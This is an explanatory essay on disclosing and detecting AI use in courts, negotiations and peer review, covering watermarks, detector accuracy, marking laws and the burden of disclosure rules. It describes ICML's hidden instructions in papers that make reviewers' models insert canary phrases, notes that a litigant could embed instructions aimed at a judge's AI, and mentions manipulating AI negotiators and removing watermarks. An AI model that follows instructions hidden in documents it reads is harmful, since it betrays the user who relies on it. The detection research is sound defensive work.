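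This danger gives someone who delegates a negotiation to an AI a reason not to tell the opponent which system they use. They could still disclose that an AI is negotiating, though even that may be enough for a dishonest opponent to try to manipulate it. Conferences that announce AI reviews have to accept the same risk, but they can check submissions for hidden text before a model reads them.

### Disclosures as weapons

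A party can also exploit its opponent's use of AI without finding anything wrong with the opponent's argument. In *Mayar*, the clearest documented case, the US State Department tried to defeat a family's motion over a missing AI certificate, but the judge refused. Another judge refused a similar attempt by Warner's former employer, which had demanded her AI records.

Attacks have worked better when they exposed a mistake. In 2025, music publishers suing Anthropic over copyright told the court that an expert declaration by an Anthropic employee cited an article that didn't exist. The article was real, but Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation, and Claude got the title and authors wrong. The judge struck the paragraph that relied on the article and said the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. But the citation error didn't show that the employee's statistical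 reasoning was wrong.

None of these disputes involved a party who truthfully disclosed AI use at the start and then lost because of it. Attacks on parties who disclose may be rare, or they may influence judges without appearing in a ruling. Courts could discourage them by requiring anyone who objects to AI use to identify a specific harm, such as a false statement or a breach of confidentiality.

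A negotiator can't ask a judge to enforce such a requirement. If a buyer says she used a chatbot to help value a house, the seller can dismiss the figure without looking at the comparable sales behind it. Her best reply is to show him those sales, which she could have done without mentioning the chatbot.

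## Can undisclosed AI use be detected?

A seller can't tell from the number whether a buyer's offer came from a chatbot. Detection software has more to examine in a brief, a cover letter or a review. The best detectors now recognise most text written entirely by AI, and they rarely flag text written without it. They do much worse when a person wrote the text and AI polished it, and almost nothing reveals AI advice that someone put into their own words.

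### A signal in the choice of words

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets someone recognise AI use later. In a simple text watermark, a secret key sorts the possible next words anew at each step into favoured words and others. The model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the favoured words in a text.

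Google's SynthID-Text builds on this idea, as Dathathri, See and colleagues explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A small version of SynthID-Text would choose each token like this:

1. It combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random number.
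2. From that number, it gives every possible next token three scores, each 0 or 1.
3. It draws eight candidates using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first score in each pair, breaking ties at random.
5. It repeats this with the second score for the remaining four and the third score for the last two. The winner is the next token.

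Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds instead of three. To check a text, someone with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. Watermarked text should have a higher average because the rounds favored high-scoring tokens.

A short email is much harder to judge than a long brief, as a one-round version of the watermark shows. Suppose the two candidates are always different words. In ordinary text, each word has a 50% chance of scoring 1. In watermarked text, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so the chance is 75%. A watermarked text of 200 words would have about 150 ones instead of 100, which ordinary text would almost never reach by luck. A watermarked text of 20 words would have about 15 instead of 10, and ordinary text would reach 15 about 2% of the time.

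The watermark also works only when the model has a real choice of words. If both candidates are the same word, the scores can't affect the result. A passage that quotes a statute would carry little or no signal, however long it is.

Google tested the SynthID-Text watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. It then added the watermark to the Gemini chatbot. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes this as the first real-world use of an LLM watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) still treats SynthID-Text as the state of the art, but reports that one of SynthID-Text's detectors, which learns from examples, becomes much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. A detector trained on chatbot answers might need retraining before a court could use it on briefs.

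### Software that reads the finished text

AI-text detectors can work without the AI company's help. Some measure how predictable each word would be to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are trained to tell human and AI text apart, using large collections of human-written texts and AI versions of them. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the text counts as AI-written. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer people who used no AI but misses more AI text.

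Pangram, the detector that several studies in this field rely on, splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It flags a window if it estimates a probability above 75% that the window contains AI text, according to NeurIPS (2026) in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, but a person may still have written some of the words.

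### A document that shows when a model has read it

ICML enforced its 2026 ban on LLMs by marking the papers it sent to reviewers, using a method that Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. The organisers hide text in each file instructing any model that reads it to include a particular phrase in the review it writes. If the phrase appears in a review, the reviewer probably gave the paper to a model.

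The phrase has to be random so that it has no connection with anyone's style. If organisers looked for expressions that AI tends to use, a reviewer who naturally writes that way could face a false accusation every year.

The organisers also need many possible phrases. In one version, Rao and colleagues picked the review's opening words from 1,200 combinations. That might be enough for one review, but it could produce up to 44 accidental matches among 53,000. In another version, the model had to cite an invented source with a random surname and year, chosen from 109,989 possibilities. On average, the citation appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written test reviews.

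ICML randomly assigned each paper two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper for AI models to include both in a review, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time. The organisers looked for reviews that contained both phrases and checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

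They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. A rough calculation shows how it can be so low. If every review written without AI contained seven phrases from the dictionary, the chance that a given review's seven included both phrases assigned to its paper would be about 1 in 690 million. Across roughly 53,000 reviews, the chance of even one such match would be about 0.00008.

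The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for having more than half of their reviews flagged. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These came from 398 of the flagged reviewers, who had to review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. The rejections also affected their co-authors, who may have known nothing about the reviews.

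### Why ICML caught so few people

The 506 reviewers ICML caught were less than 5% of the roughly 11,000 under the ban. Yet in a later survey that excluded them, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM.

Models that ignored the hidden instruction explain little of this gap. If models followed it 80% of the time, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 990 in total. The main reason for the gap is that the method detects only one way of using AI. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to smooth her own paragraphs may never give it the paper. Another may ask it to explain a proof but write the review himself, so the phrases never appear in his text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that they might catch only the most careless reviewers, who pasted a model's output straight into the form. The method was also public for almost the whole review period.

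Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged only about 2.9% of reviews by reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs, although 91.5% of those surveyed said they had used one. The test therefore misses most AI use even when people have less reason to hide it.

If the survey is representative, ICML caught about one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban. A purely self-interested reviewer would then have reason to obey the ban only if being caught were at least about six times as bad for them as obeying it.

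Marking documents suits an organiser who both hands out the material and sets the rules, such as an employer giving a take-home test. A litigant who marked a brief would be giving hidden instructions to any AI tool the judge used, which the judge probably wouldn't welcome.

### How accurate are detectors?

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-source detectors on 788,984 peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences, half written by people and half by five models from 2024. The best detector, Binoculars, caught only 17% of GPT-4o's reviews when set to wrongly flag about one in a thousand human reviews. The researchers raised this to 64% by comparing each review with an AI-written review of the same paper.

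Commercial detectors have done better in more recent tests. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took reviews from 2017 or earlier, which no chatbot could have written, and had newer models review the same papers. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used about 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction, to compare the detector Pangram with ordinary chatbots that they asked who had written each text. One of these researchers works for the company that makes Pangram.

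| Test | Detector | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, reviews | Binoculars | 45–85%, depending on the model | about 1% |
| Saha and colleagues, reviews | Pangram 3.0 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues, reviews | GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 20–94%, depending on the model | 0.02% (1 of 5,000) |
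| Desai and colleagues, mixed documents | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| Desai and colleagues, mixed documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |

The last column gives each detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. This rate is now very low for the best detectors, but the amount of AI text they miss varies far more.

Nakajima and Mizuno found that the detector Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. A detector they trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the same approach had caught over 99% of the previous model's. When they ran 23 specialised detectors together, the detectors caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged about one in eight human abstracts.

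Pangram retired the tested version in September 2026, so the current one may do better with Muse-Glimmer. But the next popular model could cause the same problem. A journal that relies on a detector should test it again whenever such a model comes out.

Ordinary chatbots have only recently become successful at detecting AI writing. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months early. The accusation against the author failed, and the story won the prize.

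Chatbots can also identify individual writers. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous ICML reviews from 2020 that had never been public. If conferences let authors check the reviews of their papers for AI use this way, some authors could learn who their reviewers were.

### The trouble with polished text

Detectors have the most difficulty with text that a person wrote and AI then improved. Saha and colleagues instructed models to polish the grammar, flow and clarity of human-written reviews without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, although both also had a "Mixed" label.

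Under a policy that allows polishing, each of those labels could lead to a false accusation. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had polished all of them, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

A complete ban on AI also forbids using it to polish text, and detectors may miss this use. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", compared with 10.5% for GPTZero. Pangram could therefore protect most people who only polish from being wrongly flagged under a rule that allows polishing, but it would miss most of them under a complete ban.

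Detectors also can't tell whether a reviewer did the thinking. Saha and colleagues had models write full reviews from a paper and the main points of a human review of it. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these reviews "AI", even though the main criticisms came from a person. A programme chair who saw only the label couldn't tell these reviews from ones that AI had invented.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much higher rates for abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. These figures count every abstract that scored above a middle threshold, while Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI". The texts and the edits also differed. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues note that in one of their collections, a text counts as AI prose after an edit that changed about 2% of its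 words, while Pangram ignores editing below a certain level. Rule-makers need to decide how much editing matters before they choose a detector.

### When accusations are wrong

Even a good detector can lead to many false accusations if few people use AI. Suppose a court screens 10,000 texts, and AI wrote 2,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 1,800 AI texts and 80 human ones, so about 4% of the texts it flags are human-written.

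Now suppose AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000. The same detector correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 98, so about 35% of flagged writers in this court are innocent. Someone who sees only the claim "99% accurate on human text" might wrongly assume that a flagged writer is almost certainly guilty.

At the false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, only about two people would face a false accusation in either case. But using a detector less cautiously can easily lead to more false accusations. In the admissions study, Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" labels as AI and accepted low-confidence results. The risk also grows with each text a person submits. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, about 3% of honest applicants who submit three essays will have at least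 one flagged.

Detectors may repeatedly make errors about the same people. In a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test as AI-written. Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes, but a detector with a low average error rate can still wrongly flag a few people's writing every time.

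The most extensive recent use of a detector shows how hard it is to use one fairly. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The detector Pangram gave 28.2% of the 969 submissions its maximum score. The organisers then shortened the passages it scored separately to about 100 words, so that a little AI text would affect less of the overall score. They rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal and asked those who had submitted another 123 for evidence, such as a version history showing their work before they used AI.

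Probably few of the rejected authors had used no AI at all. None of the 159 comparison papers, from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, scored even 50% with Pangram's normal windows. It's harder to know whether some authors had used AI only to polish their papers. The organisers tested different kinds of AI help on just ten samples of text, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. Saha and colleagues warn that their results, from short reviews, can't settle the question for full papers. A paper has many windows, but its author's style could trigger the same error in most of them.

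The threshold also depended on what authors had declared. The organisers rejected 22 papers that scored at least 50% because their authors had said they used no AI or had made no declaration. Authors who admitted using AI generally faced rejection only if their paper scored at least 80%, and many of those between 80% and 90% could submit evidence. This penalises false declarations, but it also leaves authors who truthfully declare no AI use less protected against a detector's mistake than those who admit using some. It would be fairer to let everyone in the lower range respond before a decision.

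### What watermarks and detectors can't reach

A watermark appears only in text from companies that choose to add it, and editing weakens it. Dathathri and colleagues also point to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. No company controls what those models write, so nobody can ensure the text carries a watermark. Someone could also forge a watermark, so a court shouldn't treat one as conclusive.

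In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider plausible, any watermark in a text can be removed without reducing the text's quality.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper limit on how well any detector can perform. If a detector is shown one human text and one AI text and must say which is which, its chance of answering correctly can't exceed 1/2 + d − d²/2, where d measures how much the two kinds of writing differ overall, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). The limit is 100% when d is 1, 68% when d is 0.2, and 50%, the same as guessing, when d is 0.

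In a reply the same year, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a detector can work even when AI and human text differ only slightly, if it sees enough text from the same source. The 2026 tests suggest that fully AI-written documents still differ a lot from human ones, so this limit on detection doesn't yet matter much for a long brief, though it could matter more for a two-line message.

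Private advice is the largest gap in detection, because the user may not copy a single sentence. Desai and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked chatbots who had come up with a text's ideas, separately from who had written the words. Some texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas in 98% of a small sample, and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A story contains many choices about characters and events, but a negotiator who follows a chatbot's advice to open at $9,000 reveals only one number, which a person could easily have chosen.

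### Do marking laws help the other side?

Three major jurisdictions now require some AI companies to mark their systems' output. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December. It doesn't apply when the AI only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. If a litigant uses a chatbot to tidy their own paragraph, the provider may therefore not have to mark the result.

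California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio and offer the public a free tool to check for it. The law doesn't cover text.

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and cover text. AI services must add visible labels to some kinds of output and hidden labels to file metadata. A service can omit the visible label if the user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. People who publish AI-generated content online must declare it.

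In a lawsuit, these laws would help most with evidence. If one side submits a recording of a phone call, a hidden mark could reveal that AI made it to the other side, who could then ask an expert to examine it. A missing mark wouldn't prove the recording was real, since it could come from an AI system that doesn't add one.

A mark in a brief would help much less. The opponent would need a tool that recognises that company's mark, and a positive result would show only that AI had produced some of the words, not whether the cited cases exist. A label stored with a file describes only that file, so it wouldn't cover a court document that later used some of its text.

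Negotiators would gain least from the three laws. A long proposal written by a European chatbot might carry a detectable mark, but a brief counter-offer probably wouldn't contain enough text to carry one. China requires people to declare AI content when they publish it online, but not when they send a private message to a seller. None of the three laws requires a negotiator to tell an opponent about a chatbot's advice.

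## How heavy is the burden of disclosure, and can it be reduced?

Most disclosure rules depend on people reporting their own AI use, because private advice leaves almost nothing to detect. Writing the disclosure statement is usually the quickest part. People first have to find out which rule applies, remember which tools they used and decide which ones the rule covers, and someone then has to read the statement.

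### Learning the rule and keeping track

*How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 167 of these bodies had no AI policy in July 2026 and only 19 required parties to disclose AI use. Those requirements differ widely. The Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board requires one sentence saying that the party used AI, while the Alberta Utilities Commission requires parties to say which paragraphs involved AI and how. People appearing before most Canadian courts and tribunals don't have to disclose AI use, but they have to look up the rules to be sure.

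By early 2024, some U.S. federal districts had two or three different AI orders from separate judges, Law360 reports. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, warned that lawyers who work in several courts would make mistakes trying to follow them all. He and the law professor Maura Grossman preferred one rule for each district. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California later adopted a single rule for its own filings.

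Keeping track of AI use is harder for a team than for one person. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of California required the lead trial lawyer to verify AI-generated content personally, although in a large case someone more junior usually checks the citations. She also advised lawyers to save their prompts. Grossman expected some lawyers to avoid AI altogether rather than meet such requirements. If Grossman is right, the burden of disclosure includes the loss of useful help, which nobody seems to have measured.

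A lawyer who takes over a case may also have to disclose AI use in work done before they joined. Canada's Federal Court expects them to make their best efforts to declare any earlier material they have reason to believe contains AI-generated content, according to Mondaq's *Updated Federal Court Notice on the Use of AI Generated Content*.

Even people working alone forget what the AI did. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people came up with ideas and wrote text, with and without AI. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had mixed their work with the AI's.

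### Deciding what counts

The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) defines AI as any technology that "simulates human intelligence", including systems that generate text, recommendations or predictions. Read literally, this definition covers a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. The UNC Law Library notes that many court orders confuse AI in general with generative AI.

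A rule can instead depend on what the AI did to the document. The Civil Justice Council took this approach to witnesses in its final report of October 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The council's working group said it was concerned with the result and not the tool. The council recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements.

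Witnesses would then have to decide what counts as influence, instead of whether a spelling checker is AI. Lawyers fear that even routine preparation and research could count, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. If a witness asks a chatbot which emails to reread before she writes her statement, it's unclear whether the chatbot has influenced her evidence or only helped refresh her memory.

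Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure policies, most of which closely followed the policies of four professional societies. None of the four societies specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

The surveyed researchers didn't agree on which uses of AI should be disclosed either. On a five-point scale, writing or editing code averaged 2.96 and making or changing figures 3.00, both close to the midpoint. They agreed more on what a statement should say, and 71% wanted authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed tasks the authors had done without AI, which respondents considered the least necessary detail.

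### Does a form help?

DAISY is an online form that asks authors how much AI helped with six kinds of activity, such as coding and drafting, and turns the answers into a statement. Its designers estimate that it takes five to ten minutes. That is very little work for each paper, but it adds up across a conference. Completing the form once for each of the 19,525 ICLR papers that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined would have taken about 1,600 to 3,300 hours in total.

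DAISY's designers tested the form by having 31 researchers write a disclosure statement about one of their own papers, first without help and then with the form. Each statement earned one point for each of six details: the tool, its version, where in the paper it was used, for what purpose, how much, and who takes responsibility. The average score rose from 1.90 to 4.42 with the form. Only 16% of the unaided statements said where in the paper AI had helped, compared with 81% of those the form produced. The researchers felt about as comfortable with the form's statements as with their own, and nearly half liked their edited version of the form's statement best.

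The higher score is not surprising, because the form asks for the details that earn points and everyone used it second, after some practice. A more complete statement also isn't necessarily more accurate. The form gave "ChatGPT 5.2" as an example, and ten of the 31 statements named that version. One participant had written "GPT-4o" without the form and "ChatGPT 5.2" with it. They may have corrected a mistake or copied the example, and there is no way to tell which without records of their AI use.

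The form reminded people of uses they had overlooked. One participant at first thought they had nothing to disclose, then decided that their translation tool and advanced grammar checker counted. A form like this would help a court or journal that wants to know about such uses, but others would do better to list the few uses that matter.

### The reply that a certificate takes one line

Supporters of disclosure can point out that the statement may be very short. The sample certificate that Wang offers to lawyers who used no generative AI is a single sentence, and it doesn't count towards the page limit. Checking citations isn't extra work, because lawyers must do that anyway.

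A one-line statement is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but it reduces only the writing. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign Judge Wang's certificate, so they all have to know whether it is true. A one-line statement also tells the reader little, and if more detail is required, filers must again track and sort their uses of AI.

Disclosure may also create extra work for the opponent. Paul Crampton, chief justice of Canada's Federal Court, said in National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* that a party who knows about AI use may check each citation much more carefully. If the citations are correct, that party has done the extra work and found no errors. The Civil Justice Council worried in its interim report that statements about AI could raise more questions for the court and add to delays.

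Disclosure also doesn't shorten a long AI-written claim. Sir Colin Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit for self-represented litigants outlining their case (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). A limit would reduce the judge's reading without anyone having to ask about AI.

Magistrate Judge Fuentes withdrew his disclosure order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*. Even a slight burden is enough to justify dropping a rule that no longer does much good. Other judges have continued to issue disclosure orders, so they evidently still see a benefit.

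Canada's Federal Court kept its disclosure rule, but few lawyers follow it. Chief Justice Crampton told Law360 Canada that more than half the audience at conferences raise their hands when asked who uses AI, yet very few lawyers have declared it in their filings (*CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). Some of the lawyers who use AI may never have used it in a way that the rule covers. But the declaration is already short, so its length probably isn't what stops the others, and a shorter one wouldn't persuade a lawyer who fears the reader's reaction or has never heard of the rule.

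### Six narrower rules in one dispute

Suppose a tenant sues her former landlord for an $1,800 deposit in a small-claims court that allows lawyers. She has no lawyer and uses a free chatbot to draft her claim and tidy her account of a phone call in which the building manager promised to overlook a worn carpet. The landlord's law firm writes its reply using research software with built-in AI and lets an AI agent make settlement offers in disputes this small.

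If both sides had to disclose all AI use, the firm could write a standard paragraph once and reuse it in hundreds of cases. The tenant would have to discover the rule, work out whether her phone's dictation software counts, and perhaps risk losing her claim over a missing certificate. Narrower rules would change how much each side has to do:

| Rule | What the counterpart learns | Cost | Enforceability | Risk of stigma |
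|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only delegated decisions | that AI is deciding or conducting the exchange | low | weak, because a person can approve decisions unread | high for people who delegate |
| Disclose only for testimony and tests of personal skill | whether the words or the skill are the person's own | moderate | moderate, through follow-up questions | some, but on a point the evaluator has to judge |
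| Tell only the referee | nothing | the same to write, less for the opponent to read | weak, because the opponent can't challenge the statement | low, unless the referee also decides the case |
| Agree on AI use at the outset | whatever the parties agree to share | high for a small dispute | good if a referee can enforce the agreement | low if both sides use AI |
| Answer only when asked | whether AI was used, if someone asks | none for most people | weak unless someone suspects AI use | moderate, because the question may imply suspicion |
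| Certify accuracy without mentioning AI | that someone vouches for the work | low for lawyers, higher for others | strong for citations | none |

A rule that required disclosure only of delegation would put the burden on the landlord's side. The firm would have to add a sentence to the agent's first message, and the tenant might then hold out for a better offer. She wouldn't have to disclose her chatbot, because she decides what to file. Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey gives this rule some support. Compared with when the question didn't mention supervision, respondents rated disclosure about half a point more necessary when AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and 0.44 points less necessary when the author did most of it and checked the AI closely. But the firm could avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every offer without reading it.

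Under the testimony rule, the tenant would have more to do. The firm can interview the building manager and type up the answers, but the tenant would have to write her own account of the phone call without a chatbot's help, or disclose that she used one. Exempting dictation and translation would make this easier. The rule also covers the evidence the judge most needs to assess, since the tenant and the manager may remember the call differently. The Civil Justice Council's recommendation wouldn't settle the tenant's position in England, because its working group wasn't asked to consider self-represented litigants, though the group called for urgent work on guidance for them.

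If the tenant disclosed her AI use only to the referee, the firm wouldn't learn of it, but in small claims the referee is the judge, who usually decides the whole case. The tenant would still have to find and complete the form, and the court would have to read it. Judges also generally avoid private communications with one side, so they would need a good reason to keep the statement from the landlord.

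Agreement at the outset suits larger disputes. The Civil Justice Council heard that parties already cooperate when they use AI to search documents for a case, and it knew of no disagreement about this that a judge had needed to settle. ICML did something similar when it let authors choose a policy before reviews began. But if the landlord's lawyer charges $300 an hour, two hours of negotiation would cost a third of the deposit. The tenant wouldn't pay that bill, but with no one to advise her, she might have to accept terms the firm drafted.

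Having to disclose AI use only when asked is no burden in most cases. Singapore's courts don't require lawyers to volunteer AI use, but they may ask a court user to declare that they followed the guidance on it. Judges in England and Wales are similarly advised that if a self-represented litigant's document looks as if a chatbot helped, they can ask about it and about any checks the litigant made.

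In the deposit case, the burden depends on who may ask. If the parties may ask, the firm can put the question in every standard letter, while the tenant may not think to ask whether a person is making the offers, so she would bear most of the burden. If only the judge may ask, the tenant avoids routine questions from the firm, but her polished English may attract more suspicion than a lawyer's. The judge could avoid singling her out by asking both sides the same question.

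A certificate of accuracy is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can look up a citation without proving who or what wrote it. Ontario's civil rules require lawyers and litigants to certify that the authorities in every written argument are authentic, whether or not they used AI. The landlord's firm should already be checking its citations, so the certificate would add almost no work. But the tenant may never have used a legal database, and if the chatbot gave her two court decisions, she would have to check whether they exist.

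The court could help the tenant check her citations. As Macintosh Zheng points out, telling people to verify their work doesn't show them how. Canada's Social Security Tribunal tells parties in plain language to search legal databases for each case, and warns that a case they can't find may not exist. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University told Law360 that judges could check self-represented litigants' citations with the research tools they already have. The tenant could also leave out the two decisions, since her claim depends mainly on the lease, the photographs and the phone call.

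But a certificate about citations wouldn't reveal to her that an AI agent was making the landlord's offers, or to the judge that a chatbot had tidied her account of the phone call.
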